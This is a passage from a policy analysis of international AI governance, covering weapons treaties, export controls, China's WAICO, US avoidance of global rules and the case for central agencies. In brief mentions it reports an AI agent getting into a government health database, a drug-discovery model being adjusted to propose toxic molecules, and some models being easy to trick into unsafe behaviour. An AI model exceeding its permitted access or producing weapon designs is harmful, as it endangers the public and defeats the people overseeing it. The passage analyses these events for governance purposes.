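| Did the rules work together? | Mostly | No, until 2019 | No | No: bank rules rewarded buying swaps from a lightly regulated seller |
| Years from warning to repair | 9 (2004 to 2013), with tests still unfinished | 21 (1997 to 2019) | About 8 (2005 to 2013) | 11 (1998 to 2009) to an agreement; about 15 to binding American clearing rules |

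The dates involve some judgment. If we count the guideline on particle size, rather than the 2013 decision, as the repair for nanomaterials, the wait doubles from 9 years to 18.

Research on overlapping institutions raised the possibility that powerful states might want to control a risk and be able to, yet fail for years because it crossed too many mandates. Of the three cases, HFCs come closest to this. Governments had listed them as a problem in 1997, and some later used the division between the treaties as a reason not to act, though those governments also had financial reasons. The American government did not want to control credit derivatives, and work on nanomaterials was slow mainly because it was difficult and short of money.

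Three cases can't show how often divided governance fails, especially since their outcomes were known before anyone chose them. People also remember crises better than overlaps that institutions quietly resolved. Credit derivatives are a looser comparison than the other two because they are a financial technique rather than a technology. A swap is worth something only if a court will enforce it, which gives governments a form of control over the market that they don't have over a stolen copy of an AI model.

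Refrigerants are also easier than AI for an international body to monitor from abroad. Scientists at a monitoring station in South Korea can estimate eastern China's HFC-23 emissions without entering a factory or asking China's permission. An AI model that a company uses only in-house produces no comparable emissions for outsiders to measure.

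## Do the rules on weapons and dual-use exports cover general-purpose models?

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member countries, have to go inside factories. Much of what they inspect is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes, since many chemicals that could go into a weapon also go into medicines or plastics. Governments therefore have decades of practice at writing rules for things that, like general-purpose AI models, are harmless in most hands.

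### Rules by purpose and rules by list

A dual-use rule can cover things by purpose or name them on a list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does both.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, research or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the "general purpose criterion" and explains that it applies whether or not the chemical is on any list. For example, chlorine, which water companies use every day, is a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to kill people.

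The convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. These lists give inspectors something to count but go out of date. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a family that was not on the schedules, and the convention's members did not add that family until November 2019. The attack was still illegal, because the attackers' purpose made the chemical a weapon.

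For chemicals, rules based on purpose and rules based on lists work well together. The purpose rule covers new substances, but inspectors can't observe purpose, so they use the lists to decide where to look.

### Why a model fits neither

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers equipment only if it was "specifically designed" for use with chemical munitions. Developers train general-purpose models to sell them for peaceful purposes such as writing, coding and research, and any ability to help with weapons is a by-product. A general-purpose model is therefore not a chemical weapon under the convention, whatever its capabilities.

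The amount of a toxic chemical that a company holds is evidence of what it intends. If it has tonnes of the chemical and no customers, it needs to explain why. With a model, quantity doesn't show intent, because a chemistry student and a poisoner each need only one copy, and the copies are identical.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory that unavoidably makes a highly dangerous chemical as a by-product does not count as a weapons plant if the chemical is no more than 3% of its total product and the factory is open to inspection. A dangerous ability is similarly a by-product of training an AI model, but nobody can express it as a percentage of the model.

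A list of models would raise a different problem, which is deciding what to include. Names would go out of date within months, and anyone who downloads an open model can modify it. A threshold for training compute, like the EU's, is easier to apply but misses small models built for one field. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of outside experts, mentions a study in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model and got it to propose tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. These were only predictions, but the model was nothing like a frontier model.

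Rules could instead apply to what a model can do. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes testing models of any size for weapon-related abilities, using standard tests with fixed data, scoring, conditions and hardware. It warns against relying on quizzes, because a model can answer detailed questions about chemistry without being able to do the design work. This approach suits AI better than the other two. Testers would still miss some abilities, and governments would probably have to keep some of the tests secret.

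The nearest thing to an upstream weapons rule is part of a product law, the EU's AI Act. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the Act's preamble lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. Developers who signed the EU's code of practice must assess their models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But the Act may not cover specialised biological models such as ESM3, because its definition of a general-purpose model is ambiguous for models that work with proteins instead of human language.

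### What the weapons bodies have done about AI

The OPCW has taken AI seriously. Its working group of 15 experts met during 2025 and reported in March 2026. The EU and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted one of the three main meetings, a degree of cooperation between rivals that most AI forums lack.

The group concluded that AI is a "cross-cutting" issue and could help people design harmful chemicals faster and with less expertise. But half of its 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, such as processing countries' declarations or training inspectors. To address the risks, the group wants the OPCW to keep monitoring the technology, list the companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and warn them about misuse. It gives particular attention to tools that anyone can use without proving who they are.

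None of this would bind a developer. The group also wants a list of warning signs that national authorities could use to recognise misuse. It suggests unusual patterns of queries as one sign, but normally only the company running the tool can see these. The OPCW would therefore need companies to pass this information on, which the recommendations do not require them to do.

The group was also concerned about automated laboratories that customers can hire over the internet. Inspectors have traditionally looked at who buys chemicals and equipment, which may give them only partial information if a customer never handles either. But these laboratories have owners and physical locations, so the OPCW's usual methods suit them much better than a file of model weights.

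The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. It relies mainly on national laws and on information that governments share with each other (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Governments began negotiating a binding agreement to strengthen the convention in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. A working group has been trying again since 2023, and any member can block the result.

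In August 2026 the chair of these talks, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, mentioned reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he warned that such abilities might outpace governments' capacity to prevent their misuse. The same day, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, helped run a simulation for diplomats on AI-enabled biological threats.

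The text under negotiation, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), was much milder. It encouraged members to watch "emerging and converging technologies" and to voluntarily share their views on the risks. Later drafts went further in one useful respect, since negotiators agreed in August that a new scientific group would report to members every year.

By the end of that session the negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, but no country has to stand by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole document. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over exports, in which some countries want easier access to biological technology for peaceful purposes while others insist on their right to refuse a sale.

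The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General Guterres told the group the convention still had no permanent body to assess scientific developments and no way to verify compliance. The members' next Review Conference is in 2027 and the one after that is in 2032, so Meyer wanted decisions that the 2027 conference could put into effect at once.

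In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Such a system would use AI to check whether countries were complying, which is a different task from checking what AI models can do.

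A treaty can still have an effect without inspectors. CBW Events notes that biological weapons have not spread nearly as widely as many people feared fifty years ago, and credits much of this to the Biological Weapons Convention. But that record largely reflects restraint by governments, so it is weaker evidence about a person working alone with a model, who may not care about commitments between governments.

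### Where civilian rules stop and military talks begin

The main civilian instruments do not cover military matters. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law. The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue also leave out military matters.

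Governments had practical reasons for these exclusions. EU treaties leave national security to each member country, and some governments would probably have rejected a human rights convention that covered their armies.

Governments put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, and a group of government experts has met on the subject since 2017. Chesterman describes its progress as halting at best, with long arguments over what counts as an autonomous weapon and what "meaningful human control" requires. Countries better able to deploy such weapons have tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding limits.

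The group's draft texts describe weapon systems that can select and attack targets without a person intervening. A model that summarises intelligence reports for an officer is not such a system, even if the officer uses the summary to choose a target.

The REAIM process (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, covers intelligence, planning and logistics as well as weapons. Its 2024 document, which about 60 countries endorsed, also says that governments should prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But the process produces only voluntary statements. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present supported the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

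Chesterman thinks people have discussed civilian, military and advanced AI largely in separate communities, and cites the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as a sign that the distinctions between the three kinds of AI may be blurring.

### One model on both sides of the line

Anthropic sells its Claude models to banks, programmers and hospitals. It also makes versions called Claude Gov for national security agencies, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

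The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

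The two assurances fall under different international processes. The UN expert group discusses autonomous weapons but has not produced binding rules. Mass surveillance is a human rights issue, and the Council of Europe convention lets governments exempt their national security agencies. The company and its customer therefore argued in American courts about questions that governments had been discussing in Geneva for more than a decade.

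| What happens to the model | EU AI Act | Council of Europe AI convention | UN autonomous-weapons group | REAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A European bank uses it | Covered | Covered, where ratified | No | No |
| An army uses it to analyse intelligence | Use excluded | No | No | Voluntary principles |
| It chooses targets in a weapon that fires without human approval | Use excluded | No | Under discussion | Voluntary principles |
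| A security agency uses it to watch citizens | Use excluded | Governments may exempt this | No | No, unless the agency is military |
| Its developer tests it before release | Covered, if meant for the EU market | Mostly no | No | No |

More law applies than the table shows. The laws of war apply to attacks with any weapon, and human rights treaties protect privacy whatever technology a government uses to invade it.

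Separating military from civilian rules also does less harm when models are developed than when they are used. The EU AI Act exempts only exclusively military systems, so a developer that sells a model to both banks and armies must still evaluate and secure it before selling it in Europe. The military version benefits from much of that work. The Act would not cover a model that a company built only for an army, and it might not cover later changes to a version like Claude Gov.

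### Export controls

Export controls apply to both civilian and military technology. The main international list of dual-use goods comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. It has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Japan and most of Europe, but not China. The members agree on the list by consensus, write it into their own laws, and decide for themselves whether to license a sale. They also tell each other about certain sales and refusals. The arrangement is not a treaty, and it has no power to punish a member that ignores the list.

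In December 2013 the members tried to control hacking tools because they were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They listed products for creating and operating "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. They also listed the technology for developing such software. But security researchers exchange this kind of information whenever they explain a flaw to a foreign company that needs to fix it.

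In 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed applying the control, but withdrew the proposal after strong objections from researchers and technology companies. American negotiators then sought changes at Wassenaar. In December 2017, four years after adopting the control, the members changed a few lines of its text to exempt people who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States did not apply the control until 2022.

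Even the corrected control would fit today's models poorly. It covers products "specially designed" to create or deliver intrusion software, and Anthropic did not design Claude Mythos Preview specially for that. If the members extended it to anything *capable* of the task, it would cover Mythos Preview along with most good coding models, and would again hinder people trying to fix software.

The United States briefly tried to control exports of models themselves. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced that companies would need a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exemptions for many companies from allied countries. Companies were to comply from May, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Chesterman notes that the administration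 kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips.

Chips are also much easier to control than model weights. They are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, and a buyer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model, whereas a single copy of the weights is enough to run one.

The January 2025 rule would not have covered downloadable weights. Wassenaar's controls generally exempt technology and software that are available to the public without restriction, and American law has a similar exemption for published material. Without such exemptions, a professor might need a licence to publish a paper. But the result is strange for AI models, because a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for anyone to download.

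Governments could narrow the exemption and require a licence before publication, as the Dutch government did with the bird flu paper. They would have to act before a model is released, because afterwards there is no exporter to license. They would also need China's cooperation, since Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models.

Other risks that arise before use fall outside export control altogether. Licensing requirements don't stop someone from stealing a model, and a developer that uses a model only on its own computers in its home country exports nothing.

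### What the bans already settle

Defenders of the weapons treaties can reply that nobody needs to show that a model is a weapon, because the treaties already ban any weapon that somebody might make with it. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", and the Biological Weapons Convention has almost the same wording. A nerve agent is therefore equally illegal whether its maker got help from an AI model or a textbook. Governments also have to apply the bans to people on their territory, so the bans cover private criminals as well as states. On this view, a new treaty on AI-made weapons would add little and might suggest that such weapons had been legal before.

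This argument is right about chemical and biological weapons, and it settles whether the misuse is illegal. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because no treaty bans cyber weapons as a class. The Budapest Convention requires its members to outlaw hacking tools only if they are "designed or adapted primarily" for committing crimes. This again excludes general-purpose models, although using one to break into a computer without permission is still a crime.

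The bans do much less to help detect or prevent the misuse. A purpose-based rule applies only once somebody has a hostile purpose, so a developer that trains a model with a dangerous ability, guards it badly or publishes it has usually broken neither weapons treaty. Inspectors might find the chemical afterwards, if the person making it bought enough material to attract attention. Until then, prevention depends on the developer's filters and on suppliers refusing suspicious orders.

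Governments could interpret the treaties more broadly than they do now. Supporters of DNA screening already rely on the phrase "any necessary measures" in the Biological Weapons Convention, and a government could reasonably argue that the phrase also obliges it to make AI developers test their models for biological risks. This interpretation would not require an amendment, but each government would decide for itself which measures were necessary.

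Chesterman points out that the US government's review of frontier models before release is voluntary and that its testing process is classified. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, the OPCW would have no clear right to be told.

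## Do governments play AI forums off against each other?

A government that dislikes what one international forum may decide about AI can take the subject to another forum or create a new one. A company can move its work to a country with looser rules. This is regulatory arbitrage rather than forum shopping, because the company is choosing which law applies to it, not which institution will settle a question.

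### China builds a forum

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai. He also presented a thirteen-point plan that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), emphasised multilateral work on AI safety and infrastructure.

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries soon joined, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37. They include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, but not India or any member of the G7. WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The organization was still settling its leadership in early August.

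WAICO's priorities are to train people, match countries that want AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI. None of these published functions would let WAICO inspect a model or stop its release.

In June 2026, shortly before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared the proposed WAICO with fourteen other institutions and agreements. They recorded how each one admits members and rated its breadth from 0 (a small club) to 1 (open to every state). They also gave each founding text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on several principles, and combined five of these into an index:

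orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2 to +3. These are some of the results:

| Institution or text | Who can join | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| China's 2023 AI initiative | Any state | 1.00 | +1.5 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club members | 0.40 | +2.0 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 |
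| UN Panel and Dialogue | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Network of national AI institutes | States with shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States with shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | Countries in the region | 0.33 | −2.0 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines open membership, no test of political values, and an agenda that puts development first. This seems right as a description of what China proposed, but the scores are fragile. The study compares a founding speech with negotiated laws, and founding speeches tend to be broad. Nobody has checked whether a second group of coders would give the same scores. UNESCO's recommendation is only half a point from China's 2023 initiative, so a small change to the score for one principle could close the gap.

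The index is also a poor guide to how an institution would treat frontier models. Because it subtracts safety from development, an institution that cares a lot about both can get the same score as one that cares about neither.

Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, impose no political conditions, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group. The first 37 members fit these predictions well, although at least three (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) also belong to the Global Partnership. The predictions were fairly safe, since China had already said which countries it wanted to help.

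Experts disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 describes it as part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions. He expects members to get used to China's approach there and then promote it in more influential forums, which would be regime shifting. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová thinks WAICO mostly formalizes help that China already gives to individual countries.

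So far, Blablová's account fits the evidence better, because China's concrete promises are mainly training, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system. The UN has not treated WAICO as hostile either. Guterres attended the launch and called it a "natural development" of China's earlier initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

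WAICO could become a real rival in technical standards. WTO members generally have to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. In a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's appeal judges refused to count a standard as international because the body behind it was not open to every WTO member. WAICO is open to any state, so it would be more likely to pass that part of the test. If WAICO and an older body published conflicting standards for AI products, governments would have a reason to choose between them.

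### The United States and the universal forums

In 2024 the United States sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI, and China sponsored one on helping poorer countries build and use AI. Each country supported the other's resolution, and both resolutions passed without a vote.

American policy changed when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The table shows what the two governments did at the main meetings before and after.

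| Meeting | What governments had to decide on | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A statement on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| AI summit in Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| G7 summit in Canada, June 2025 | A statement on using AI for prosperity | Supported | Not a member |
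| G20 summit in Johannesburg, November 2025 | A wide-ranging declaration that mentioned AI | Boycotted the summit | Supported |
| UN General Assembly, February 2026 | Appointing the Scientific Panel's 40 members | Voted against | Voted for |
| AI summit in New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary statement on spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

The General Assembly vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The Panel can only assess evidence, so the United States was objecting to any UN role in AI rather than to a particular rule. The New Delhi statement was easier to sign because it was voluntary and gave no institution new powers. Even in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

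In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US administration accused many international efforts of promoting "burdensome regulations" and worried about growing Chinese influence over them, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The administration would rather set standards in practice by getting other countries to use American technology. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. He preferred to work with like-minded countries, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

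The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to bring friendly countries together to secure supplies of chips and other things that AI needs. At the group's second summit, in June 2026, the US administration presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and again rejected a global framework (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Like WAICO, Pax Silica mostly concerns who gets AI and on what terms.

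The administration does accept some international work on AI risks. American finance officials joined the G7's May 2026 promise to map cyber risks from AI models. The United States also chaired the G20 in 2026, when the FSB sent its letters on frontier AI. In both cases, financial officials who already knew each other worked on a narrow problem.

In September 2026 France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes France's argument that AI makes dual-use expertise in cyber, biology and chemistry easier to get, which would bring the subject within the Council's remit. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister announced that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government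 database of health statistics.

Kratsios told the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China's stance is more welcoming than Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is", which Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts with Xi's position. But China risks little by supporting oversight in general when the United States can be relied on to block it.

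### Britain tries the G20

Britain started the summit series at Bletchley Park in 2023 but joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to act as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI.

On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". Governments would agree that people must be able to intervene in what advanced AI does, that incidents should be reported, and that AI needs independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). He argued that AI able to improve itself "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

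The Compact addresses some of the right problems, since its independent checks and incident reports could cover testing and internal deployment, which sectoral bodies miss. The G20 is a sensible place to try, because it includes the United States, China, India and the EU, and has created institutions before, including the Financial Stability Board. But the G20 can't make law, so countries would have to implement the Compact themselves.

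The timetable is also slow. The G20 leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026), and frontier developers will probably release several more models before then.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also plans to seek this international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This order is questionable because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could apply to at least one frontier developer without anyone else's consent. A law would also give Britain a working example to show the G20, though the government may fear driving investment away.

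Moving from a summit series to the G20 resembles forum shopping because it is a choice between existing forums. But Britain seems to be looking for a forum where the United States and China will both agree to something, rather than one that would let Britain avoid a rule.

### Why developing countries want broad membership

A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, while seven developed countries belonged to all of them (UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*). The countries left out had little chance to influence the agenda. A group of rich countries that host AI companies will naturally spend more time on the risks of advanced models than on whether a school in Zambia can afford to use one.

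Access can also disappear without warning. In June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Blablová thinks such sudden changes may make China look like the steadier partner.

Chinese models are often cheaper, and users can download many of them. Shortly before WAICO's launch, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as one of the world's three best models on one index. But it also mentions reports that Chinese government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to keep letting foreigners download the companies' model weights. A country that relies on either power could therefore lose access to future models.

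Many developing countries respond by joining several groups. Kenya belongs to WAICO and was also a founding member of the network of national AI institutes. It can get training from WAICO and testing expertise from the network, and neither requires it to leave the other. This is sensible hedging rather than forum shopping, because Kenya isn't seeking a particular decision from either.

Universal forums give poorer countries votes they lack elsewhere. Those votes can change things only if the countries with the technology accept the result. The same problem arose when governments argued about the internet.

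### The 2012 split over the internet

In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have more say over the internet, partly through the ITU. The United States and its allies wanted to leave it to existing organisations such as ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, then under a contract with the US government.

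Near the end of the conference, Iran called for a vote on a sentence about every member state's right of access to international telecommunications services. The sentence passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions, and the United States announced that it would not sign the treaty. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign, 89 did so at the conference. India and Kenya were among the 55 that did not, so the dispute did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones.

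The majority won the vote but gained little control over the internet. The main passage on the internet was in a non-binding resolution attached to the treaty. ICANN kept its role, and the 1988 treaty continued to govern relations with the countries that stayed out. A majority in WAICO or the UN would face the same difficulty if it adopted rules for frontier models and the United States refused to apply them.

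In 2012, governments could choose between ICANN, which already coordinated part of the internet, and the ITU, which could adopt a treaty. Frontier models have no equivalent of ICANN, so if governments can't agree on a forum, the developers and the few governments that can control those developers will continue to make the decisions about these models.

### Companies that move

There is little evidence so far that frontier developers are moving abroad to escape safety rules. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters there. Moving would not exempt a developer from the EU's AI Act, which applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them.

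Developers can avoid a market more easily than they can relocate. In 2024 Meta released Llama models that could process images but did not license them to companies based in the EU. Controls on chips have also affected where companies work. Some Chinese companies have reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use American chips they were not allowed to import.

The chip example suggests that developers will move training across borders when a rule affects them enough. Most safety rules require little of them, which may be why they have not moved to escape those rules. A strict national rule on training or internal deployment would be a better test, and might well cause some companies to move.

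### Shopping, or avoiding every forum with power?

A government looking for a favorable forum on an AI product has several to choose from, because trade, privacy and standards bodies may all cover it. But hardly any international body can impose requirements on the training, testing or internal use of a frontier model.

The United States' behavior looks more like avoidance than forum shopping. If it were forum shopping, we would expect it to ask an institution other than the UN to set rules on the risk of losing control of AI. Instead, it has opposed global rules altogether and offered Pax Silica, which deals with other subjects.

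China's behaviour is harder to classify. It calls for global governance at the UN and has also built a new organisation, WAICO, which looks like the competitive regime creation that Morse and Keohane describe. But it has not given WAICO any published power over Chinese developers. If China cuts off foreign downloads of its models' weights, its own agencies will make that decision. The American government likewise acted alone when the two American models went offline in June. Both governments are willing to control frontier models but have not let an international body do so.

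The Security Council is the one forum that could act, because it can make decisions that bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered all states to help keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and it could in principle order them to secure dangerous AI models. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council can act only if both agree.

The US and China have made a small start outside the Council. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on AI. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan thinks it could usefully cover ways to test models for cross-border threats. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents. No institution limits what they can do to each other over AI in the way the WTO does in trade, so they have taken one of the hardest problems to private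 talks.

A defender of the United States could reply that it is reasonable to avoid a UN body that might move slowly, favour governments that censor the internet, or give Chinese officials information about American models. These are fair objections to particular institutions, but they don't explain why the United States voted against appointing a scientific panel that can't demand information from anyone.

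The best example of a contest over real power involves the EU, which can impose binding rules on developers of the largest models before release. In 2025 the American government objected to the EU's code of practice for these models, and it has used trade talks to press the EU to loosen its digital rules generally. Moving a regulatory dispute into trade talks, where the United States can threaten tariffs, is much closer to forum shopping. It also fits the prediction that governments will fight over forums mainly when the outcome matters.

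### Can rival forums help?

Rivalry between forums may still do some good. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) describe the costs of dividing a subject among forums, but they also accept that competing forums can experiment and adapt. If WAICO finds a good way to train regulators in poor countries, other organisations can copy it.

Competition can also make the rivals more generous. China has outlined plans for about 5,000 training places through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, according to Chatham House. *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026) describes a wider Chinese strategy of offering open models, lower costs and infrastructure. If the American government wants other countries to choose its technology, it has a reason to improve its own offer. Rivalry between election monitors had a similar effect.

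Wider participation could help with safety too. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western models. WAICO's members are likely to use these Chinese models heavily, so they would benefit if WAICO encouraged better safety testing. Chinese developers might also accept a testing standard from WAICO that they would ignore from a Western club.

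However, experiments only teach us about what somebody tries. WAICO and Pax Silica are experimenting with ways to spread AI and win partners, but neither has tried to inspect frontier developers or limit what those developers do in-house. Rivalry could even make such limits harder to adopt, because a government competing to supply the world with AI may not want to hold back its best model.

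## Would a central agency or better links between agencies close the gaps?

If governments decided to give international bodies real power over frontier models, they could create one central agency or link existing bodies better. Cihon and colleagues treat centralization as a matter of degree. Governments have put most trade rules under the WTO, for example, but have spread environmental policy over hundreds of treaties.

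### What happened when governments centralised other subjects

A central body can influence decisions well beyond its own subject. According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of clashing with the WTO. The UN Environment Programme has no such authority over environmental treaties, and the bodies that run them have fought over jurisdiction and adopted contradictory policies. Other institutions might defer to a strong AI agency as those negotiators deferred to the WTO. Such deference isn't always good, because some of the trade restrictions they avoided could have been useful.

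Centralising also saves money and staff. Under a divided system, a small environment ministry has to send people to many meetings and write a separate report for each treaty. Every AI body also needs machine learning experts, who are scarce and expensive.

The main drawback of a central agency is the time needed to negotiate it. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations to take longer when a few states hold most of a technology, or when companies know much more about it than governments do, and both conditions apply to AI.

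A central agency can also be hard to change once it exists. The International Labour Organization struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made its rules and who took part. With a single agency, lobbyists have only one body to influence, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic. But dividing a subject among several agencies doesn't prevent corporate influence, since rich companies, unlike poor countries, can afford to send people to every forum.

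Strict rules tend to keep states from joining. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States has since left twice. With several separate agreements, a powerful state can at least join the ones it likes.

A central agency would leave governments fewer forums to choose from, which could be good or bad. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from the UN's trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums when arms control talks stalled, and got a ban in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

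Separate bodies sometimes coordinate without a central authority, and may even merge. The trade agreements that began in 1947 led to the WTO, but this took almost five decades.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of how a central agency is designed matter more than whether governance is centralised. A badly designed agency could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would block better efforts. They recommend deciding only after watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps.

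The 2020 paper covered AI in general, including driverless cars and privacy. The trade-offs are different for a body that deals only with training, testing and securing frontier models. Such a body could be useful with few members, so it could set stricter rules even if they deterred some countries from joining. But delay would hurt it more, because developers now release new models every few months.

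### Several institutions, and who would give them power

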